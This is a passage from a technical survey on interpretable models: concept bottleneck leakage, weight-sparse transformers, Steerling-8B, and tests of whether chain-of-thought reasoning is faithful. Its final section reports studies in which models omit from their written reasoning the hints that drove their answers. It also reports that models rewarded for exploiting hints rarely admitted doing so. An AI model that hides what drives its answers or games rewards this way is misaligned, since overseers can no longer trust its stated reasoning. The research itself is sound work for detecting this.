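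*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) measures how removing leakage affects performance. The training penalises each internal value z_j for carrying information about the image beyond its own concept, which amounts to reducing I(Z_j; X | C_j). The table shows the results with the strongest penalty. Leakage here is the percentage of uncertainty about omitted, task-relevant factors that the internal values remove beyond what the concepts remove.

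| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary network | Accuracy: usual bottleneck | Accuracy: strongest penalty | Leakage: usual → strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 100.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 | 28.1 → 0.0 |
| Shapes3D | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 | 18.1 → 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 18.5 → 17.6 |
| CUB | 77.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 | 3.8 → 2.4 |
| AwA2 | 91.6 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 1.4 → 0.7 |

In the first two datasets, the task was to identify an object's shape, and the concepts were weak predictors of it. The usual bottleneck was still almost perfectly accurate, so its accuracy must have come mostly from leakage, and it collapsed when the leakage was gone. The accuracy losses on the other three datasets look tolerable, but they don't show how much accuracy a fully strict bottleneck would lose, because the penalty removed only part of the leakage there, and hardly any on CIFAR-10. A lighter penalty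 didn't reduce accuracy on CUB, but it also removed less leakage.

### Measuring leakage

Accuracy can't reveal leakage, since a leaky model may predict both the concepts and the label perfectly. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose a score that compares each estimated concept ĉ_i with its true value c_i:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

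In the four-species example, the label has two bits of entropy. The true wing colour carries one of them and the leaky score carries both, so CTL is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A related score, ICL, measures how much more information the estimated concepts contain about each other than the true ones do.

Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple shapes, and both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept estimates with their true values, one model was as accurate as a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. CTL distinguished the two. Across eight test settings, its correlation with this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so it is useful as a warning but only roughly predicts how much accuracy a model will lose when its concepts are corrected.

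A low leakage score doesn't establish that the concepts matter to the prediction. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.0017 for an energy-based concept model and 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck. It explains that the energy-based model predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so label information didn't have to leak through them. Leakage estimates also depend on the method. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their measure depended on which classifier they used to compute it.

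### Concept embeddings

A concept embedding model represents each concept with two lists of numbers, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", both computed from the image. If p is the estimated probability that the concept is present, the label predictor receives

v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻.

A person corrects the concept by setting p to 1 or 0. Training includes random corrections so that the model learns to respond to them.

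This recovers the accuracy. In Almudévar and colleagues' tests on CUB, the embedding model identified 77.5% of birds and the ordinary network 77.4%. But both v⁺ and v⁻ for "red wing" can also contain information about the beak, or the species itself, so someone who sees only p cannot tell what else the label predictor received.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the displayed concept scores were enough to reproduce the model's performance. An embedding model was 76.9% accurate, but a simple classifier that received only its concept scores reached 69.7%. When the models learned from concept labels for each photograph, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. The same kind of classifier nearly matched the model when given the full embeddings, so the embeddings contained the information missing from the scores.

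Embedding models can still respond well to corrections, but the evidence on how well is mixed. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that, on CUB, supplying true concept values improved an embedding model less than it improved an ordinary bottleneck. Parisini and colleagues warn that embedding models with more leakage can gain more from corrections, so a large gain does not prove that the concepts explain the prediction.

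### Side channels and the case for leakage

A side channel gives the label predictor some unnamed values z alongside the concepts. In the bird example, z could carry the beak's shape. The model would then be fully accurate, and correcting the wing would not change the beak's shape. The explanation "The prediction depended on the red wing" would be true but incomplete.

Ordinary training does not ensure this division of labour. The side channel can also carry the wing colour, and the label predictor may then ignore the named concept, so correcting that concept will not change the predicted label. Koh and colleagues gave this as a reason that a side channel prevents clean interventions on a single concept.

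*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should control leakage instead of eliminating it, because real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. It calls leakage "benign" if the extra values carry what the concepts omit and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a correction overwrites. To encourage this, training includes the label loss computed with every concept set to its true value.

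Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on CUB with only 22 concepts. A strict, independently trained model was 47.6% accurate. A model with 500 additional unnamed values was 73.3% accurate, predicted the concepts about as well and benefited more from corrections. For a typical species, 4.3 of the five largest weights in the larger model's label predictor were on the same concepts as in the strict model, close to the 4.5 that two strict models shared.

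This is good evidence that the leaky model used the concepts, but weaker evidence that they explained its predictions. As in the 200-term additive model, hundreds of small contributions can outweigh the five largest, and the unnamed values evidently mattered, since accuracy was 26 points lower without them. Interchange interventions on the unnamed values, with the concepts held fixed, would show how often those values determine the predicted species. But for someone who wants to be able to correct an accurate model, I think Espinosa Zarlenga's case is strong.

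### When a true correction makes the prediction worse

People will rarely check all of a model's concepts, so partial corrections matter most in practice. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set S of concepts as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_S is the expected loss after those corrections and R_∅ the expected loss without any. They prove that the two conditions for benign leakage do not rule out harm. In their construction, the information about the concept stays exactly where it should, the unnamed values carry almost everything the concept omits, and correcting the concept still increases the expected loss by as much as one likes. The proof shows that such cases exist, not that they are common.

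In their experiments, harm was greater when concept sets were less complete. Training on fully corrected concepts reduced the harm from correcting every concept, but didn't reliably prevent harm from correcting only some. They therefore added a penalty for any increase in loss as corrections accumulate. Using this penalty together with the training on corrected concepts substantially reduced the harm from partial corrections while preserving accuracy on both concepts and labels.

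However, correcting a concept can make a prediction wrong even when the explanation is faithful. Suppose a model predicts species A if "red wing" and "red tail" are both true or both false, and species B otherwise. In poor light, it marks both concepts as false for a bird that has a red wing and a red tail, and correctly predicts A. Correcting only the wing changes the prediction to B, which is wrong, although there is no leakage and the model followed its rule. If poor light usually hides both colours at once, correcting only wings will make the model less accurate on average. Measuring whether corrections improve accuracy therefore doesn't establish whether the concepts have the effects that their names imply.

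### Concepts without human labels

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text, can estimate whether a phrase such as "hooked beak" fits a picture. Developers can use these estimates instead of human concept labels. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the resulting concept models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, which suggests that their concepts also leave out relevant information.

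Automatic labels don't prevent leakage either. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because this helps it predict "male". A reader of the explanation would think age had influenced the prediction.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses written captions as the bottleneck, and a text classifier predicts the label from the caption. For images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, adding one phrase associated with the right class to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, which shows that the classifier responds to its caption. But the experimenters used the correct label to choose the phrase, so the test is more like giving a hint than correcting a mistaken description. It also doesn't show that the caption's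 original words describe what is in the image.

Self-explaining networks learn their own concepts while learning the task. One part of the network computes concept values h_i(x), another computes relevance weights θ_i(x), and the prediction is a weighted sum:

score = Σ θ_i(x) h_i(x).

This has the form of a linear model, but the weights can change with every image. If they could change freely, the network could set every h_i to 1 and encode the entire decision in the weights. Developers therefore add penalties (regularisation) that keep the weights stable between similar inputs and the concepts distinct. A strong penalty makes the explanation hold over a wider range of inputs, but it can reduce accuracy by preventing the network from fitting patterns that change abruptly. People still have to work out what the learned concepts mean. Koh and colleagues found that the clinical concepts were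 harder to recover from a self-explaining network (error of 0.68) than from a bottleneck trained on them (0.53).

Two other readable designs for image classifiers have no list of named concepts that could be incomplete. A part-prototype network compares regions of an image with examples learned in training and adds up the similarities. This restricted form can still reduce accuracy. The explanation "this wing resembles that wing" can also be wrong about the location, because positions in a deep network's internal maps need not line up with positions in the image, as Saralajew and colleagues point out.

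A B-cos network is built so that its whole computation on a given image reduces to one weighted sum of the pixels. The contributions add up exactly to the score, but the constraint on each layer may reduce accuracy. The weights also depend on the image, so erasing a region can change the weights everywhere else. A region's displayed contribution may therefore differ from the effect of removing it.

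### Do concept scores respond to what they name?

In a strict bottleneck, the prediction depends on the value labelled "red wing", but the network may compute that value from something other than the wing. This is hard to notice on CUB because Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote, to reduce noise in the original annotations. A network that recognises the species can therefore predict every concept perfectly, even for body parts that are out of view.

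Saralajew and colleagues found that these shared labels matched the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A classifier given the individual annotations identified at most 37.5% of the birds, while concept models commonly exceed 70%. A model could exceed 37.5% using only the named concepts, because each photograph had a single annotator, annotators made mistakes, and a network can detect finer differences than yes or no. But the gap is large enough to question where the models get the rest of their information.

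Much of this information came from outside the relevant part of the bird. The researchers trained concept scores without species labels, then fitted a simple classifier to the scores. The classifier was 72% accurate when the scores could use the whole image, 43% when each score depended on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and 16% with patches of 9 by 9. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% with the whole image to 90.4% with the larger patches and 76.2% with the smaller ones, so some of the lost information was probably legitimate evidence about the concepts.

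Restricting the model to small patches let the researchers see which patch produced each score. With the shared labels, the patch was near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the model often used the head to predict what the rest of the bird looked like. Training on the individual annotations changed these figures to 59% and 46%. Species predictions based on the scores also became less accurate, falling from 43% to 25%. Some of that loss may come from noisier labels, but the better-grounded concepts were less useful for identifying birds.

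The researchers also blurred the part of the bird that each concept described. In the embedding model, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, so a user watching the scores would have seen almost no change even when the model changed its answer.

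## Can a language model be built to be readable, and at what price?

A network that identifies birds can base its prediction on about a hundred named concepts, but such a short list would leave out most of what a language model needs to continue contracts, computer programs and jokes. Many researchers who want a readable language model have therefore simplified its wiring or internal values and named the parts afterwards. Their small models can match ordinary ones, but only with far more computing. One design takes an estimated 8 to 14 times as much to train, and a design that people can trace down to single connections takes 100 to 1,000 times as much. Designs that need less extra computing leave more of the model's workings opaque.

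### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In an ordinary, or dense, network, almost every weight is non-zero, so each unit's value depends on every unit in the layer before it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers with most of these connections removed. Transformers, the usual design for language models, alternate attention components with MLP blocks. Each component takes its inputs from a shared list of values, called residual channels, and adds its outputs back to it.

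Training starts with a dense network. After each update, the procedure keeps only the weights largest in magnitude in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number kept falls over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remains nonzero in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The procedure also zeroes most activations, typically keeping the largest quarter at each location. Spreading one concept over many units takes many connections, so a network with so few is less able to do it.

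The models learned from Python code that earlier OpenAI models had generated. To study them, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable holds a set and with "+=" if it holds text.

The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each task. A circuit's nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a component reads from or adds to a residual channel. Its edges are the non-zero weights between them. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data. An optimiser adjusts all the switches together to reduce the task loss plus a penalty for every node left on. The researchers kept the smallest circuit that reached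 a task loss of 0.15, meaning the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to correct answers was e^(−0.15), or about 86%.

Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss (average cross-entropy on ordinary code). Each circuit was sufficient for its task and also necessary, since the model did much worse at the task when the researchers froze only that circuit's nodes.

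### Closing quotation marks and counting brackets

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It depends on attention, which compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position and copies values mainly from where the two match best. The circuit works like this:

1. At the opening quotation mark, the first MLP block produces a detector signal, which is positive for either kind of mark, and a type signal, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
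2. A later attention head uses the detector signal as its key, so it gives most of its weight to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the type signal from there to the end of the text, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

This circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in the training data.

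Another circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. In an invented example, two open brackets among 10 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates nested lists from flat ones. But two open brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, so we would expect the model to wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket.

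Gao and colleagues confirmed that the unpruned model makes this mistake. They also got it to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in an earlier comment. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability. These results are good evidence that the explanation is faithful, because it correctly predicted errors on inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

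The researchers examined only three circuits by hand, all from tasks that looked simple, and each circuit took about a day. Their description of the bracket circuit still leaves out 59 units with another 1,217 connections.

### Can pruning invent a circuit?

Pruning can produce a circuit that performs a task differently from the original model. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that their circuits are usually smaller than a dense model's. Drori then invented a nonsense task. In sentences such as "when Leo arrived, …", the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of the answers right. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about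 10 nodes.

Switching off most of a network changes what the remaining nodes do, and the optimiser can search for changes that happen to produce the right answers. In one of Drori's circuits, a node responded to female names after pruning but to male names in the intact model. In another, an attention head focused on the name in the intact model but spread its weight evenly over the sentence after pruning.

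The circuits could also fail where the model succeeded. Drori pruned a model on sentences such as "when Leo arrived, Mia greeted …", where the answer is "him" because Leo is a man. Every sentence used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. The intact model was right about 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on that shortcut. Of Drori's 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer on same-gender sentences.

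Drori set switched-off nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages but may have made the circuits less faithful. The experiments therefore show that a small circuit with a low task loss is weak evidence about how the intact model works, but not that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong. The necessity test only partly fixes this weakness, because a model can depend on the same nodes as the circuit but use them differently.

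Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages is a lenient test. A stricter test gives each supposedly irrelevant node the value it takes on other inputs, and they found this much harder to pass in early experiments. Predicting how the intact model will behave on new inputs, as they did with brackets, is a better check because the prediction can be wrong even when the pruned circuit performs well.

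### Can people interpret a single weight?

Drori blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid pruning and instead study when each weight matters. They set one weight to zero, run the model on a body of text and record where its predictions change most. They then use a commercial language model to generate, from those places, up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

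To test a rule, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where the rule holds. Let CE₀ be the intact model's cross-entropy, CE_removed the value with the weight removed everywhere, and CE_rule the value with the weight restored only where the rule holds. Then

recovery = 1 − (CE_rule − CE₀) / (CE_removed − CE₀).

A perfect rule recovers all of its weight's effect, and its opposite, which restores the weight only where the rule does not hold, recovers none. The weight passes if the rule recovers at least 75% of the effect and the opposite rule at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half the text, because a rule that always applied would recover the whole effect without explaining it. The *import* or *from* rule recovered 100% of its weight's effect, and its opposite recovered none.

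The table gives the percentage of sampled non-zero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose scores were reliably high across ten new samples of text. Pythia-70m is a small public language model.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
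| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Sparse training raised the share of reliably interpretable weights from 1.5% to 9.6%. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the test for reliable interpretability. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but not the order of the four models.

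The paper's abstract reports that 12 to 31% of the sparse models' weights are interpretable, but the strictest test supports only about 10 to 15%. By that test, most surviving weights have no short description that remains accurate on new text. The true share may be higher, because the rules use only nearby tokens and would miss, for example, a weight that matters only inside quoted text. A successful rule identifies when a weight matters but not what it does, so it explains less than the quotation-mark circuit does.

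### What sparse weights cost

Gao and colleagues measure capability by pretraining loss and readability by the average number of edges in the circuits for their 20 tasks. When they kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits became smaller but the loss rose. When they made the network wider and kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, the circuits became smaller and the loss fell. A wider network has more places for the same number of connections, and each unit has fewer of them.

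But the wider network takes more computing, even though nearly all its weights are zero. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. The 16-fold difference in circuit size comes from comparing models matched on loss, so it doesn't account for the extra computing.

Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. Modern AI chips multiply large, solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, the circuits built for this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the more flexible circuits that can skip zeros perform about 60 trillion. Skipping zeros can therefore save time only if fewer than about 6% of the weights are non-zero, and the team found that it helped in practice below 1%.

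The sparsest models are well below that level, but training them still involves large dense calculations. The procedure computes an update for every weight, including those currently at zero, and then determines which weights to keep. The optimiser also stores running averages for all of them. Better software could reduce some of this waste, and so could stopping so many neurons from becoming permanently inactive during training. Gao and colleagues argue that these improvements could never close the whole gap, because even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra space to route each weight separately.

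The team has also been unable to scale its sparse models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and it thinks such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls interpretable pretraining "a downside of our approach", but the team accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean. On this view, the sparse models are mainly useful for learning how language models work.

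### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", small functions that translate between the two models' activations before every attention component and MLP block. They penalised translation errors during training. They also ran hybrids that start in one model and cross a bridge into the other, and penalised any difference between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's.

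The researchers then changed one channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. In a text with a double quotation mark, they set the sparse model's type signal to the value it would have for a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. When they changed a channel that helps the sparse model tell whether a line of code should end in a colon, the dense model's prediction moved in the right direction, but less strongly.

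The dense model keeps its speed and accuracy, but training the sparse companion takes extra computing. An explanation of the companion can still be wrong about the original, because the two successful changes show only that particular channels correspond, not that both models perform the task in the same way. Gao and colleagues suggest building bridged models for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests, because covering everything a frontier model does would be too expensive.

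### Sparse values instead of sparse weights

A less demanding approach leaves the weights dense and restricts which values can pass between layers. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) puts a bottleneck before every MLP block that lets only a few features through at a time. Sparse autoencoders describe an already trained model in terms of similar features, but here the MLP block has to compute its output from the features themselves.

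A wide bottleneck at every layer would normally require storing a huge dictionary with one direction for each feature. Mack and colleagues instead calculate each direction from the feature's number, written in binary. Each coordinate of the direction is positive if a chosen subset of the binary digits contains an even number of ones, and negative if the number is odd. For feature 5, which is 101 in binary, a coordinate that uses the outer two digits is positive because both are ones, and a coordinate that uses the left two is negative because only one of them is.

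These directions are nearly perpendicular, so features interfere little with one another. In the larger model, which has 2,048 channels, the cosine of the angle between any two directions is at most about 0.045. The model searches a hierarchy and scores only the features below those already active, so it doesn't have to check every feature. The directions are arbitrary, and they gain meaning as the rest of the network adapts to them during training.

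The researchers compared these models with dense models of similar size, which they trained to about the same validation loss. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a passage, and LAMBADA tests whether it can predict the last word of a passage.

| | Readable, 1.3 billion weights | Dense, 1.3 billion | Readable, 203 million | Dense, 203 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
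| Training tokens (billions) | 20 | 3.0 | 20 | 2.1 |
| Validation loss | 2.808 | 2.828 | 3.133 | 3.135 |
| HellaSwag accuracy (%) | 38.5 | 37.0 | 36.0 | 34.6 |
| LAMBADA accuracy (%) | 31.1 | 29.3 | 23.3 | 22.9 |

The readable models scored slightly higher, but they trained on about seven to nine times as much text. A dense model trained on all 20 billion tokens would almost certainly have beaten them. Mack and colleagues accept this and estimate that training a readable model of the larger size to a similar capability costs 8 to 14 times as much as training a dense one. They conclude from the scores that the bottleneck puts no obvious ceiling on capability. That is reasonable at this scale, but the models are small and both benchmark scores are low.

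Trying to make the model's features more selective also involved a trade-off. A version of the larger model trained with extra penalties for this purpose scored 26.4% on LAMBADA, below the dense model's 29.3%.

Mack and colleagues report that the features were at least as good as those of a sparse autoencoder at identifying known properties of text, and better in tests that changed a feature and measured the effect on the output. The bottlenecks cover only the inputs to the MLP blocks, so these features do not explain how the attention components work.

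An older design called SoLU changes only the neurons' activation function. It multiplies each neuron's input by that input's softmax share, so a strongly active neuron suppresses the others. If two neurons receive inputs of 4 and 1, their outputs are about 3.8 and 0.05. More neurons then respond to a single recognisable concept. But Barez and colleagues explain that the suppressed neurons still carry many mixed concepts, and a later normalisation step can amplify their faint signals. Drori found a similar problem in pruning. A circuit with only a few of the nodes that favour the right answer produces a weak signal, and normalisation scales it up. When Drori prevented this, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

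Making attention sparse seems to reduce performance much less. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers fine-tuned a trained language model until each attention head focused on a few specific tokens. The model's performance stayed close to the original's. This sparsity makes it easier to see where information comes from but does not make the MLP blocks readable.

### Named concepts in an eight-billion-parameter model

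The largest of these readable models is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. Its final layers are a form of concept bottleneck. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), claims that the interpretable parts reduce performance only slightly and that the penalty doesn't grow with model size.

To create the concepts, Guide Labs first used software to extract hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merge them into more than 33,000 concepts. The company then trained an annotator, which labelled over a trillion tokens of text. This replaced human labelling with a large computing job, and any errors the annotator made became part of the training data.

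Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and can generate several at once. Just before the output, its concept module splits the network's internal state into parts whose contributions add up exactly to the score for each possible token. A user can therefore see how much a concept such as "legal language" raised a token's score, and can remove that contribution.

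Guide Labs also passes information through an unnamed channel to keep what the named concepts omit. Its post *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* therefore exaggerates in describing a module that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". As in image classifiers, the unnamed channel can also carry information that belongs to the named concepts. Madsen and colleagues report that larger models send more of each prediction through concepts and separate the named and unnamed parts more cleanly.

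The company's best evidence on performance comes from its smaller experiments. It trained two kinds of language model with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of computing effort, so the models without the module are close to matched baselines. Madsen and colleagues describe the penalty as a small, fixed shift in the scaling exponents, the powers in formulas that describe how models change with computing effort. If that shift affects how quickly prediction error falls, the performance penalty may not be fixed, because a readable model would need a slowly growing multiple of the baseline's computing to match it.

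Steerling-8B has no such baseline. Madsen and colleagues compare it with open models of similar size that used about 2 to 16 times as much computing, and report that its average benchmark score is within about 10% of theirs. Those models also differ from it in data and design. The small experiments predicted Steerling-8B's validation loss to within 0.11, or about 12% in perplexity. An error that large could hide a modest penalty that appears only in larger models.

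A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training the model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without giving those concepts any causal effect on its decisions. The additive design partly addresses this objection, because removing a concept's contribution necessarily changes the scores of the words it contributed to. But, as with the bird concepts, the value labelled "legal language" may respond to something other than legal language, and the network that computes it is as opaque as any other transformer. Running benchmarks with the unnamed channel switched off would show how much of the model's ability the named concepts can support.

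## Is a language model's written reasoning faithful when the task requires it?

Language models can write out their reasoning in readable steps before they answer, without any redesign. This text, called a chain of thought, often makes the answer more accurate. Changing the written steps often changes the answer when the model can't solve the problem without them, but usually doesn't on easy problems. Even when the model needs the steps, they can leave out something that determined the answer.

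### Editing the reasoning

Researchers test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The model wrote 100 samples of reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences per sample. The researchers cut the samples short after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. In a separate test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and had the model continue from there.

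In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. The task was to find the share of the whole population that owns at least four, which is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The table gives results for five of the eight sets. Each change score is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

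| Question set | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Change score, text cut short | Change score, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

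The gain in accuracy from written reasoning poorly predicted how much the answers depended on it. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other dataset except AQuA. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy by 5 points and still changed many answers.

Larger models generally depended on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of the 175-billion one. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, reasoning changed fewer answers as the models got larger or the problems got easier. Lanham and colleagues therefore suggest that people who need faithful reasoning may have to use a less capable model, which would usually mean accepting lower accuracy. These results predate models trained specifically to reason in text. But *Bypassing the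 Rationale* (2026), which intervened inside newer models, also found that making a model larger without training it to reason did not make it rely more on its text.

Like ablation, an editing test can miss real dependence when there is a backup, such as a second route to the answer in the text. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) raises this problem but still says reasoning is faithful only if the answer changes, even though a model that relies on the text can reach the same answer by the second route. A model may also notice the gap or mistake left by the edit and repair it, which requires using the text.

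### Planting a hint

Researchers use hint tests to find influences on a model's answer that its written reasoning leaves out. They ask a question once without a hint and once with one, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions it.

Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to exam and graduate-level science questions. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint behind its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised these rates, but the improvement soon levelled off. Models that learned to exploit hints to earn rewards mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

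Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. Mention rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Rates may differ between studies partly because researchers define a mention differently. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

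Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, although a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In cases that fail the hint test, it replaces the whole reasoning text with three dots and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. This is a fair way to show that the text influenced the answer, but the explanation still omits one cause, the hint, which a reader would want to know about to understand why the model chose C.

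### Why a hard problem may force the reasoning into the text

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, probably around 100 in the largest current models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. Each layer can use results from the layers below it, including those at earlier positions in the text. But a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. If a problem takes more sequential steps than the model has layers, the model therefore has to write intermediate results into the text.

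Suppose that each layer can do one step of a calculation in which every step needs the previous result. A model with 100 layers doing a 250-step calculation has to write down an intermediate result at least twice, after steps 100 and 200. If someone changes the first of these numbers, the final answer will normally change too, because the model can't redo the first 100 steps and still finish without writing more text. The necessity argument for trusting written reasoning is that when a model needs to write out steps, it uses them to compute its answer.

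It's hard to tell from a problem alone whether a model needs to write out its reasoning. For example, adding 16 numbers takes 15 additions, but the model could add pairs of numbers at the same time and finish in four rounds. It's more practical to compare the model's accuracy with and without written reasoning. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) did this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, testing Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on puzzles that required following chains of rules. It was right 17.8% of the time when it answered directly, no better than guessing, and 51.1% when it wrote out its reasoning.

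### Do errors carry through on hard problems?

If the argument is right, a planted mistake should cause more wrong answers on tasks where the model needs its written reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this on problems that Google's Gemma-2-9B had already solved. They changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. When they changed a number or an operation in its reasoning on school maths problems, the model reached a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. On harder arithmetic with several steps, it did so 64.5% of the time. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were about 12% and 78%.

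Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty, but that figure oversimplifies the pattern. On the same hard arithmetic, misleading verbal statements, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer, led to a wrong result only 18.6% of the time. Mistakes did the most damage when they changed a number used in the calculation. This fits the necessity argument better than an effect of difficulty alone would, because the argument is about the particular steps that the result depends on.

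The evidence from other hard tasks is weaker. In a random sample of these, the model followed the mistake in 44% of cases according to the automatic labels, but in 24% according to two human readers. The readers did not check the hard arithmetic, where the answers are plain numbers that software can score.

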